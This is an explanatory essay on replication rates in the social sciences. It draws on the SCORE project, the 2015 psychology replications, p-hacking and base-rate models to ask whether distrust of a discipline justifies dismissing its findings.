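# Replication and Trust in Scientific Fields: Whether Distrust of a Discipline Justifies Dismissing Its Findings

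## What replication is, and the argument for dismissing a field

Researchers replicate a scientific claim when they test it again with new, independent data. Since the early 2010s, large teams have done this for hundreds of published findings in the social and behavioral sciences, and roughly half have held up. Many researchers saw this as a reason to change how they work. Some readers concluded instead that they can learn nothing from a discipline with such a record, especially social psychology.

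In 2026, the social psychologist Michael Inzlicht gave a talk at Ohio State University on how people moralize issues. One of the first questions, he recounts in *A Dean Told Me She'd Rather Not Tenure Social Psychologists* (2026), came from Hollis Robbins, an English professor and former dean, who asked, "Why should I trust anything you say?" Robbins cited a new paper in *Nature* in which about half of the attempts to replicate social science findings had succeeded. Inzlicht was one of the paper's many authors. The results in his talk were mostly descriptive (opinion polls and an analysis of news headlines), and his lab had already replicated parts of them, but he still came away thinking that the skeptics might have a point.

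Robbins only asked a question, but other people read about a social psychology experiment and say, "I don't believe anything from that field." Some people inside the discipline reach a similar verdict, as the title of Replication Index's *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026) shows. Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), in *No Replication, no Trust?*, found that low replicability reduces public trust in psychology.

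### Reproducibility, robustness and replication

An invented study helps distinguish the terms. A psychologist recruits 200 students. Half spend five minutes writing about a favor someone did them, and the other half describe their route to campus. Each student then gets $10 and may give any part of it to charity. The students who wrote about a favor give $3.90 on average, and the others give $3.00. The psychologist publishes the claim that gratitude makes people more generous.

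A colleague who takes the same data file, runs the same comparison and gets the same 90 cents has *reproduced* the finding. This is worth doing because published numbers are often wrong. The textbook chapter *Replication* describes an automated check of psychology papers from 1985 to 2013 in which about half contained at least one misreported statistical result. If the colleague analyzes the same file in another reasonable way, such as by leaving out students who gave away the full $10, and gets a similar answer, the finding is *robust*. *Replication* means running the study again with 200 new students.

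The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) gives these definitions. Usage was looser before, and the Center, a nonprofit that organizes many of the large replication efforts, had run "reproducibility projects" that collected new data. The distinction matters because a finding can pass one check and fail another. For example, the psychologist's arithmetic may be correct, but the 90 cents may be a fluke of who happened to sign up.

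No replication repeats a study exactly, since the people, the place and the year always differ. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, therefore count a study as a replication only if a matching result would raise confidence in the original claim and a conflicting result would lower it. Suppose someone runs the gratitude experiment in Manila and finds no effect, and the psychologist says that Filipino students think about charity differently. If the psychologist held that view before the study, the Manila experiment tested how far the claim extends and was not a replication.

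A failed replication is also ambiguous. The original result may have been a false positive (an apparent effect where none exists), the new one may be a false negative (a real effect missed), or the effect may occur only under conditions not yet identified. For example, Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that nerves signal by releasing a chemical, but he and others then failed to repeat the result. Researchers realized much later that the original experiment had used winter frogs and the failed ones summer frogs, whose hearts respond far less to the chemical. Most failed replications are not explained this way, but the possibility is why the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) cautions that non-replication does not necessarily mean something has gone wrong.

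### Significance, power and the weight of a result

The 90 cents in the gratitude study is an *effect size*. To compare studies that use different scales, psychologists usually divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If donations in each group have a standard deviation of $3, the 90-cent difference becomes an effect size of 0.3.

Suppose that writing about a favor has no effect. Two groups of 100 students would still differ a little by luck, and in about 3 or 4 of every 100 experiments they would differ by 90 cents or more. That frequency is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is below 5%. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the claim is false. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) calculated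 that a researcher who announces a discovery at p = 0.05 will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect if the effect is real. If gratitude truly adds 90 cents, an experiment with 100 students per group has about a 56% chance of reaching significance, so a replication of the same size would fail more than 40% of the time even though the claim is true. Reaching 80% power, the usual target, takes about 175 students per group.

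What someone should believe after seeing a result depends on two more quantities. A *prior* is the probability a person assigns to a claim before seeing the new evidence. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* gives an example in which researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The share of tested hypotheses that are true, called the *base rate*, gives a prior of 10%. With 80% power, 80 of the true hypotheses give significant results, as do 45 (5%) of the 900 false ones. A significant result is therefore correct in 80 cases out of 125, or 64%.

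The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. A significant result has a probability of 80% if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false, so the ratio is 16. The general rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, which is again 64%. The same article describes power of 30% as common in neuroscience. At that level, the ratio falls to 6 and the share of correct results to 40%.

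### How false findings get into print

That arithmetic assumes researchers run one planned analysis and publish whatever it shows. Critics of the published record mostly blame two departures from this practice.

*Publication bias* is the tendency for positive results to reach print while negative ones stay in the file drawer. If twenty laboratories test a useless treatment, on average one of them will get a significant result by luck, and a journal reader may see only that one. By an estimate that *Replication* cites, 96% of papers without a preregistration report positive findings. (*Preregistration* means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting the data.)

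A figure like that is odd, because most psychology studies had so little statistical power that they should usually have failed. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, doubt that the explanation is researchers leaving their failed studies unpublished. Researchers who have spent months on an experiment do not drop it when the first analysis disappoints. They check whether a few extreme responses hid the effect, or whether it appears only among women or on a different measure. On this account, most failed studies were published, but with analyses that made them look like successes.

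Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named the freedom to choose among analyses "researcher degrees of freedom", and they later called its misuse *p-hacking*. In *False-Positive Psychology*, they demonstrated it with an impossible result. They played 20 undergraduates either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, asked for their birth dates, and reported that the Beatles song had made listeners nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The participants were real and each statistical test was legitimate, but the psychologists had tried many analyses and reported the one that worked.

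In their simulations, when there is no true effect, a single planned test gives a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rises to 9.5% if the researcher can choose between two outcome measures or their average, 7.7% if they can add ten more people per group when the first test fails, 11.7% if they have flexibility about controlling for gender, and 12.6% if they can drop one of three experimental conditions. A researcher who uses all four kinds of flexibility gets a false positive 61% of the time.

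None of this requires bad intent. In a survey that Nelson and colleagues cite, about 65% of psychologists admitted leaving out an outcome measure when reporting a study. Critics objected that the survey did not separate well-meant selective reporting from the dishonest kind, but both raise the false-positive rate. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall in *False-Positive Citations* that everyone knew the practice was wrong in the way jaywalking is wrong, but that their own simulations persuaded them it was closer to robbing a bank.

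### From 2005 to 2015

The first prominent warning came from outside psychology. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), John Ioannidis derived the claim in his title from a simple formula and applied it to most study designs and most fields. Doubts about psychology followed in 2011, when social psychology's most prestigious journal published Daryl Bem's experiments purporting to show that future events influence people. Around the same time Diederik Stapel, one of the field's most prolific researchers, confessed to decades of fabricating data. In 2012 a team in Belgium failed to replicate a famous experiment on priming, the idea that subtle cues can steer behavior. In the original experiment, people who had read words associated with old age had supposedly walked away more slowly. Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel laureate who had featured priming in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*,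 wrote a widely circulated email urging systematic replications. According to Replication Index, he later regretted having relied on such small studies. The psychologist Brian Nosek was by then organizing replications across many laboratories. In 2015 this work produced new tests of 100 psychology studies, and little more than a third of the replications succeeded. People now call this episode the replication crisis. Nelson and colleagues reject the name because they think the crisis was the preceding decades, when psychologists could not tell true findings from false ones and did not know it.

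### Four responses to a finding

Someone who says "I don't believe it" about the gratitude study could mean several things, which likelihood ratios can distinguish. In the table, the reader gives the claim a 10% chance before seeing the study. The likelihood ratio of 16 comes from the example above, while 3 and 1/3 are illustrative.

| Response | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
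| Accepting the finding at face value | 16 | 64% |
| Discounting it | 3 | 25% |
| Dismissing it | 1 | 10% |
| Taking it as evidence for the opposite | 1/3 | 4% |

Readers who accept a finding at face value treat the study as if the psychologist had run and reported it exactly as planned. *Discounting* gives the finding some weight, but less than face value. In the example, the discounting reader still thinks the claim is probably false but has learned something from the study. *Dismissal* gives the finding no weight, so the reader's beliefs don't change. Someone who already thought that gratitude makes people generous can dismiss the study and still think so. The last response, treating the finding as evidence against the claim, is stronger than dismissal, and people easily move from one to the other ("if a social psychologist says so, it's probably wrong"). It makes sense only if the field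 is more likely to publish a claim when the claim is false than when it is true.

### The argument for dismissal

Astral Codex Ten's *Psychology Research Is Mostly Fine*, a 2026 blog essay, complains that people treat the replication crisis as having discredited all of psychology. Its sequel, *The Beauty Of Settled Science*, reconstructs how they get there. Some want to discredit the discipline because they dislike the politics of part of it, which is a campaign and not an inference. Others reason that a lot of psychology has turned out to be wrong, that they have no good way of telling the bad work from the rest, and that they had therefore better assume it is all bad. Spelled out for a single finding, and with a more careful conclusion, that reasoning becomes:

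1. Many of the field's published findings are false.
2. This finding comes from that field.
3. Nothing else known about it sets it apart.
4. So it gives no reason to believe what it claims.

Step 1 is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. Jussim (2016), in *Are Most Published Social Psychology Findings False?*, argued that even the 2015 project could not establish the stronger claim that *most* findings in social psychology are false, because the teams drew on papers from a single year and did not pick them at random. A true finding can also fail to replicate, as happened with Loewi's frog experiment.

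Step 2 requires deciding how wide the field is, which the journal's name does not settle. The gratitude study belongs to psychology, to social psychology and to research on charitable giving, and these may have different replication records. The group whose success rate someone uses to judge one of its members is called the *reference class*, and facts alone do not determine which one to use.

Step 3 depends partly on the finding and partly on what the reader knows about it. Whether the psychologist preregistered the study, how many students took part and whether anyone has replicated it are facts, but a reader who has not looked them up may honestly say that nothing sets the study apart. Deciding which of those facts should set it apart requires inference, though evidence about which kinds of study replicate can help.

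Step 4 is entirely an inference, and no replication project could directly confirm or refute it. It applies the record of a whole field to a single finding, and concludes that because the finding may well be false, it is worth nothing as evidence. Steps 1 to 3 bear on how likely the finding is to be true, but Step 4 sets its likelihood ratio at exactly 1, which means the result would be equally likely to be reported whether or not it were true.

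## What replication rates show about a field

Step 1 of the argument for dismissal is the claim that many of a field's published findings are false. The largest test of that claim comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In SCORE, 865 researchers checked published work from across the social and behavioral sciences. The program's replication study is the *Nature* paper that Hollis Robbins put to Michael Inzlicht.

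### The SCORE replications

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, began with a random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication and looked for teams with the skills and resources to repeat them. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. The papers that teams took on were therefore no longer a random sample. Psychology supplied 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the finished ones, and costly studies were harder to repeat. Nobody knows whether costly studies replicate at a different rate.

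Each team preregistered its plan after receiving criticism from independent reviewers and, if one was willing, an author of the original study. The teams collected new data for 98 papers and tested the claims of the other 66 on existing data that the original researchers had not used. The success rates were similar, at 48% with new data and 51% with existing data.

A replication counted as a success if it gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By that measure, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers supplied many claims, so the main figure gives every paper equal weight. A paper with two successes out of three claims, for example, counts as two-thirds of a success. On that basis, 80.8 of the 164 papers (49.3%) replicated. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the data, is 43.8% to 54.7%.

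Most failed replications found no significant effect (40.4% of papers), and the rest found a significant effect in the opposite direction (9.7%). Replications were thus about five times as likely to confirm the original direction as to reverse it, which counts against treating a finding from these fields as evidence that the opposite is true.

The effects also shrank. Where possible, Tyner and colleagues converted them to correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, or from about 0.5 to about 0.2 in the standard-deviation units of the gratitude example. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project replicated only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to come out positive. But about 90% of the results in a subsample of the papers were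 already statistically significant, so authors and journals had done most of this selection before the project started.

The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original study reported, but it would have less power to detect a smaller one. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study with 545 participants, the median for the replications, will reach significance only about 65% of the time. Even if every finding in a field were a true effect of that size, about a third of replications with that many participants would fail.

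A simple calculation shows what this means for step 1. Suppose that every original finding is either true or a complete false positive. A false positive still "replicates" 2.5% of the time, since 5% of replications reach significance by luck and half of those point the same way as the original. Then

success rate = share true × power + share false × 2.5%.

A success rate of 49.3% implies that about 48% of the findings were true if the replications had almost perfect power, and about 75% if their power was only 65%. Step 1, the claim that *many* findings are false, holds at both ends of that range. The stronger claim that most are false holds only if power was almost perfect, and even then only barely. Both estimates also assume that no replication failed because its own methods were faulty or its circumstances differed from the original study's.

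### Three measures applied to one result

Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of replication success, one of which was significance in the same direction. The other twelve gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The invented gratitude study, which had 100 students per group and found a difference of 90 cents, helps explain why the rates vary. Suppose a second team runs the experiment with 400 students per group and finds a difference of 45 cents.

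With groups of that size, 45 cents gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the replication succeeds by the test of significance. By a second measure, a replication succeeds if its 95% confidence interval contains the original estimate. That interval runs from 3 to 87 cents, which excludes 90 cents, so the replication fails. For a third measure, researchers pool the two studies in a *meta-analysis* and test whether the combined result is significant. The larger study gets four times the weight, so the pooled estimate is (90 + 4 × 45) ÷ 5 = 54 cents, with a p-value of about 0.004, and the replication succeeds.

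If the second team had found only 30 cents, its result would not have been significant (p = 0.16), but the pooled estimate of 42 cents still would have been (p = 0.03).

| Measure | Replication finds 45 cents | Replication finds 30 cents | SCORE success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled result is significant | Success | Success | 74.8% |
| Replication is significant in the same direction | Success | Failure | 49.3% |
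| Original estimate lies in the replication's interval | Failure | Failure | 28.6% |

Meta-analysis gives the highest rate, 74.8%, because it counts the original data a second time. Those data were published partly because they were significant, so the rate retains some of the publication bias that a replication should remove. The interval measure gives the lowest rate because it tests whether the original study got the *size* of the effect right. It counts a replication as a failure even if the replication finds a much larger effect. Other measures, such as the skeptical p-value, start from the position of someone who doubts the original claim.

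Step 1 concerns whether findings are false, so the most relevant of the three measures is whether the replication found a significant effect in the same direction. The interval measure is more useful for judging how much a policy will achieve, and it gives a worse picture. The claim that "half of social science fails to replicate" is incomplete without a definition of failure.

### Sociology, economics and their neighbors

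The overall rate covers six disciplines. The table gives results by paper, with the median correlations before and after replication. The intervals are rough 95% ranges calculated from the counts.

| Discipline | Successes / papers | Rate | Rough interval | Original r | Replication r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 8.2 / 13 | 63.1% | 37–83% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 7.8 / 15 | 52.0% | 29–74% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
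| Sociology | 9.2 / 18 | 51.1% | 30–72% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 28.4 / 58 | 49.0% | 37–62% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 17.0 / 36 | 47.2% | 32–63% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 10.2 / 24 | 42.5% | 25–62% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Education has the highest rate, but that rate is based on 13 papers. A test of whether the six rates differ gave a p-value of 0.76, which means that if all six disciplines had the same true rate, chance would produce differences at least this large about three times in four.

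The table gives no grounds for trusting economics while dismissing sociology, whose papers replicated slightly more often. The difference is also too small to rank sociology above economics, since two more successes among the 24 economics papers would have closed the gap. A study would need about 500 papers from each discipline to reliably detect a difference of nine percentage points. The samples in the table are too small even to rule out that sociology's true replication rate is 20 points lower than that of economics.

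This person may have good reasons for the ranking, but the replication record is not one of them, because a success rate of about half would justify dismissing economics as much as sociology.

### Reproducibility and robustness

Economics does have an advantage in reproducibility. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers from the same period and could get the authors' data for only 24%. They then tested 143 papers, including some for which they had rebuilt the dataset from its sources. They reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, with numbers within 15% of the published ones and p-values within 0.05.

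The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports success rates of about 91% for papers that shared both data and code, and about 38% for papers whose datasets analysts had to reconstruct from public sources such as a census. Some failures in the second group may be due to incomplete descriptions of the method rather than errors in the original results.

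Data availability and reproducibility differ between fields by more than chance would easily explain. Miske and colleagues found data for about 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, but only about 15% in the other four disciplines combined. Among the papers they could test, about two-thirds in political science and economics were precisely reproducible, compared with 38% in the other disciplines. That is a reason to expect fewer clerical mistakes in a published economics table, but not to expect the finding to hold in new data, since repeating an analysis on the same data can exactly reproduce a chance result.

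In the third SCORE study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 papers. They gave the original data for each claim to at least five analysts, who each chose how to test it. The 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, of which 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes varied much more. Of the reanalyses that could be compared with the original effect, 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of it and 57% came within 0.20.

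A single skeptical analyst was therefore likely to agree with a typical paper, but five analysts often would not all agree with it. All of a claim's analysts agreed with the original for just 34 of the 100 claims. Their estimates also tended to be smaller than the published ones, which fits the suspicion that authors had favored analyses giving stronger results, though some analysts may have wanted to find something new. Aczel and colleagues had already excluded papers whose data they could not get or whose results they could not reproduce, so agreement might have been lower in a sample of all papers.

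Agreement among analysts did not differ greatly between economics, political science and psychology, but it differed more by study design. All analysts agreed on 47% of claims from experiments but 27% of claims from observational data, where researchers must make more choices about what to include and control for.

According to the Center for Open Science, another SCORE paper found that the results of the three checks were only weakly related, so a paper's result on one is a poor guide to its results on the others. A discipline that shares its data is easier to check, but readers can't infer its replication rate from its sharing policy.

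### The 2015 psychology project

Psychology's bad reputation goes back to a smaller project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Its abstract reports that 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. The replication rate differed between cognitive and social psychology. The effects in the replications were, on average, half as large as in the originals.

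Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argued that the same data were consistent with a "quite high" replication rate. They pointed out that many replications had changed the original study. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Differences like these add to the failures that occur by chance.

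To estimate how many, they used an earlier project called Many Labs, in which 36 laboratories had all tried to repeat the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the "original" and counted how often the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval. This happened 65.5% of the time. At that rate, more than 34 of the 100 psychology replications should have failed even if every original finding was true. They also noted that Many Labs replicated 85% of its studies when it pooled the results from all its laboratories, but would have reported 34% if it had judged each attempt separately, as the 2015 project did.

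In *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), members of the 2015 team, replied that random error should push results both up and down. In the Many Labs comparison, about half of the misses were replications with larger effects than the "original", but in the 2015 project, 83% of replications found smaller effects and only 5% found clearly larger ones. They added that Many Labs had used a small, unrepresentative set of studies, and that Many Labs 3, a similar project with very high power, had replicated only 30%.

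The best point in the exchange is that effects so consistently shrank on replication. Publication bias explains why the original studies overestimated them, which neither chance nor careless replication easily does. The confidence-interval comparison is much weaker evidence. Lakens (2016) thought the 2015 team had probably been wrong to use that measure at all, because it has no reliable benchmark.

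Gilbert and colleagues also inferred from the original authors' endorsements that poor copies of the original studies had biased the project toward failure. Before each replication, the 2015 team had asked the original authors to endorse the plan, and 69% did. Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the rest. Anderson and colleagues replied that authors who doubted their own finding might have been slower to endorse a test of it, and that 18 of those who gave no endorsement had not responded.

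*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and Baranski, 2020) later tested these explanations on ten of the 2015 replications that had drawn concerns from the original authors. Experts reviewed new plans for each before data were collected. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the earlier ones, against 0.37 in the original studies. Correcting the plans did not recover the original results in these ten cases, though poor copying could still have spoiled other replications.

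Anderson and colleagues had written that optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were both possible but that neither was yet warranted. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed this as agreement that the project gave no grounds for pessimism, though it gave none for their optimism either. SCORE has since met several of their objections by using larger samples, inviting original authors to review the plans and drawing on far more journals. Its success rate for psychology was 49%, higher than the 36% found in 2015 but far below the high rate that Gilbert and colleagues thought possible.

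### Cancer biology and untested fields

If a replication rate near one-half discredits psychology, it also discredits preclinical cancer biology. Preclinical research uses cells and animals to find possible treatments before anyone tests them on patients. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington and colleagues repeated 50 experiments from 23 high-profile papers. For positive findings, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the originals. The researchers judged success by five measures, and 40% of the positive effects passed at least three. When they included experiments that had originally found no effect, the figure rose to 46%.

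These numbers are no better than psychology's, yet few people dismiss all cancer research because of them. Someone who dismisses psychology could defend the double standard by pointing out that clinical trials later test the best leads from cancer laboratories and discard the ones that fail, while most claims in social psychology never face such a test. That defense is reasonable, but it bases trust on what happens to a finding after publication rather than on its field. A psychological claim that had survived later tests would deserve the same trust.

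Other disciplines have done worse. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025), the first large replication project in its field, found that 28% of studies replicated. Many disciplines have no figure. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard et al., 2025) examined 49 papers on replication and reproducibility efforts and found that 67% of the large-scale ones were in the social sciences and 12% in the physical sciences. Psychology became famous for failed replications partly because psychologists looked for them. Someone who prefers an untested field doesn't know whether its failure rate is any lower.

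### What a rate leaves open

Even a precise replication rate would not show which findings are false. As Tyner and colleagues stress, a true finding can fail to replicate, so the 83 or so papers that did not replicate are probably a mixture of true and false claims.

Successful replication also has limits, since a field could have an excellent replication rate and still have a mistaken theory. Suppose ten teams repeat the gratitude experiment and all find that students who wrote about a favor gave more to charity. The psychologist may still be wrong about gratitude, since remembering a favor probably also puts people in a good mood, and the mood may be what makes them generous. Every replication that uses the same writing task has this problem. A flaw common to many studies in this way is a *shared error*.

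The SCORE rate also covers only part of what researchers publish. The sample included only papers with a positive claim that rested on a statistical test. Tyner and colleagues excluded claims that an effect is absent and qualitative research such as interviews and fieldwork. Most claims in the sample also differed in kind from simple descriptions, such as the share of Americans who hold an opinion. Much of Inzlicht's talk consisted of such descriptions, so the rate that Robbins cited was little help in judging whether to believe them. They can be wrong for other reasons, such as an unrepresentative poll.

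No one knows what a field's replication rate should be. A field that tests only safe ideas could replicate nearly everything and discover little, while one that takes risks will produce many false leads along with its discoveries. Tyner and colleagues conclude that the problem to solve is overconfidence in published claims, and that failure to replicate is not a problem in itself. Their conclusion is persuasive for researchers who treat a first result as a lead, but less reassuring for a government that has already based a policy on such a result.

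### Research since the reforms

The papers in the SCORE sample are between eight and seventeen years old. Many journals have since tightened their rules, and preregistration has become more common, so their replication record may be out of date. The Center for Open Science says only that reforms over the last ten years "might" have made newer work more repeatable.

Tyner and colleagues found no significant relationship between publication year and replication success (p = 0.14), although their sample ended in 2018 and would include only the start of any change. Miske and colleagues found that newer papers were more likely to come with data and code, but among the papers they could test, the newer ones were no more reproducible than the older ones.

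There is better evidence that reform can reduce publication bias. For a *Registered Report*, a journal decides whether to accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may use Registered Reports to test riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that more negative results reach print when journals accept studies in advance. The comparison does not show how often the positive results replicate.

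*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023) seemed to answer that question directly. In it, Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek and other leaders of the reform movement, described how four laboratories developed 16 new findings between them and confirmed each in a large preregistered study. The laboratories then repeated their own studies and one another's. The expected effect appeared in 86% of the replications. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the effect was on average 97% as large as before, so the shrinkage seen in the 2015 project had almost disappeared.

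*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper by Protzko and colleagues in September 2024. They had stated that they preregistered their analyses, but they had done so only for the individual experiments, not for the overall analysis behind the claim in the title. The journal also said in its notice that they had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers accepted the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration but disputed the other concerns.

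The retraction weakens the 86% as evidence for reform, because choosing what to report after seeing the data is one of the practices the reforms were meant to prevent. It does not show that the 16 effects were false, since the laboratories had tested each of them repeatedly in large samples. More fundamentally, the project had no comparison group of laboratories using the old methods, so even a flawless version could not have shown how much of the success came from the new methods and how much from picking effects that were easy to repeat.

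## False hypotheses or faulty methods: why findings fail to replicate

In *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy* (2021), the philosopher Alexander Bird argues that researchers who do everything properly will still publish many false findings if most of the ideas they test are false. He thinks people are often wrong to conclude that a field's researchers are careless or dishonest when half of its findings fail to replicate. If he is right, step 1 of the argument for dismissal can be true of a field whose researchers have all worked properly.

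### Professor S

Bird starts from a well-known experiment at Harvard Medical School. The experimenters told 60 medical students and doctors that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease and that a test for it is 95% accurate. They asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease. Almost half of them said 95%. The right answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people will usually give positive results for the one who is sick and about 50 who are healthy. Those who said 95% ignored the base rate.

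Bird then imagines Professor S, a competent scientist in a new field with little theory to guide her. Only 10% of her hypotheses are true. Her tests have 95% power and a 5% significance level, so if she tests 1,000 hypotheses, she gets positive results for 95 of the 100 true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones. That means 95 of her 140 positive findings (68%) are true. Colleagues who retest those findings will fail to confirm about a third of them and may decide that she is sloppy, though she has made no mistakes.

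More statistical power would hardly increase the share of her positive findings that are true. That share would be 69% with perfect power and still 53% with only 50% power. Most of her false findings come from the large number of false hypotheses she tests.

Some fields have good reasons to expect their hypotheses to be true. Physicists looked for the Higgs boson because the standard model, one of the best-confirmed theories in science, required something like it. Researchers testing bapineuzumab, a drug meant to treat Alzheimer's disease by attacking plaques in the brain, had much less reason to expect success, since nobody was sure that the plaques caused the symptoms. Social psychologists often have no underlying theory at all. Bird mentions a study of whether people are more creative when they literally sit outside a box. It is legitimate to test such ideas, but unsurprising when they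 turn out to be false. False findings also inspire other false hypotheses. The psychologists who claimed that "power poses" make people bolder drew on an earlier finding that smiling makes people enjoy things more, but that finding later failed to replicate.

Bird has less support for the figure of 10%. He takes it from an analysis by Johnson and colleagues. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* (Ingre and Nilsonne, 2018) reports that this analysis used the results of the 2015 psychology replications. Yet Bird himself warns that inferring the base rate from replication results assumes the explanation he wants to establish. Goodman and Greenland had already criticized *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* for a similar circularity. The example of Professor S shows that good work *can* have a poor replication record,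 but it is not evidence that psychology's record came about this way.

### Adding bias

Professor S reports every result honestly. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis allows for researchers who do not by adding a bias term, *u*, to the calculation. This term is the share of otherwise negative results that researchers present as positive, for example by choosing which analysis to report.

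Let *p* be the base rate, 1 − β the power and α the significance level. An honest test of a true hypothesis comes out positive with probability 1 − β and negative with probability β. Bias turns a fraction *u* of those negative results positive, which adds *u*β. An honest test of a false hypothesis comes out positive with probability α, and bias adds *u*(1 − α). Therefore

true positives = p(1 − β + uβ)

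false positives = (1 − p)(α + u(1 − α))

share of positive findings that are true = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

Suppose Professor S becomes biased, with *u* = 0.2. She now reports one of her 5 negative results from true hypotheses as positive, which gives her 96 true positives. She also reports 171 of her 855 negative results from false hypotheses as positive, which raises her false positives from 45 to 216. Only 96 (31%) of her 312 positive findings are now true.

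Bird's preferred remedy, at least for medicine, is a stricter significance level, but bias undermines this too. If the honest Professor S lowered α from 5% to about 0.56%, 95% of her positive findings would be true. With bias of *u* = 0.2, the same change would raise the figure only from 31% to 34%. As Ioannidis pointed out in a reply to critics of *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, bias caps the share of positive findings that are true, however small the other errors become. At this level of bias, the cap for Professor S is 36%.

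That calculation holds *u* fixed, but a stricter threshold would also make p-hacking harder. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, considered a researcher who runs up to eight studies of a false hypothesis and publishes the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is 34% at a significance level of 5% and about 4% at 0.5%.

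Ulrich and Miller also think people blame p-hacking for too much. Extra attempts produce more false positives, but they also help researchers detect real effects. Take a study with 36% power, the median in a large survey they cite. On a single attempt, the chance of a positive result is 36% if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false, a ratio of 7.2. With up to two attempts, the chances rise to 59% and 10%, so the ratio falls only to about 6. With up to eight attempts, it falls to 2.9.

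This supports Bird if p-hacking is mild. But Ulrich and Miller modeled one kind of p-hacking at a time and stopped at eight attempts. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who combined four kinds got a false positive 61% of the time. At that rate, even a study with 100% power is only about 1.6 times as likely to get a positive result if its hypothesis is true as if it is false.

### Two fields with the same record

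A low base rate of true hypotheses can produce the same replication rate as a high level of bias. Two hypothetical fields each test 2,000 hypotheses with 95% power and a 5% significance level. In the long-shot field, 5% of the hypotheses are true and there is no bias. In the careless field, 25% are true, but the level of bias, *u*, is 0.28.

| | Long-shot field | Careless field |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 100 | 500 |
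| False hypotheses | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| True positives | 95 | 482 |
| False positives | 95 | 474 |
| Positive findings that are true | 50% | 50% |
| Replication rate | 49% | 49% |

The last row gives each field's replication rate if independent teams repeated every positive finding without bias and with 95% power, counting only significant results in the original direction as replications. True findings would then replicate 95% of the time and false ones 2.5%. About half of each field's positive findings are true, so both replication rates come to about 49%, which happens to be SCORE's overall rate.

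A positive finding picked at random from either field has about an even chance of being true, but the long-shot field's methods are much more reliable. In that field, a positive result is 19 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (95% against 5%). In the careless field, it is only about 3 times as likely (96% against 32%). The careless field has as high a share of true findings only because its researchers tested hypotheses that were more likely to be true to begin with.

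Suppose both fields tested the same set of hypotheses, 25% of which were true. In the long-shot field, 86% of the positive findings would be true, compared with 50% in the careless field. So only the long-shot field's methods deserve trust, even though both fields' past findings are equally unreliable. An outsider cannot tell from a replication rate alone which kind of field produced it.

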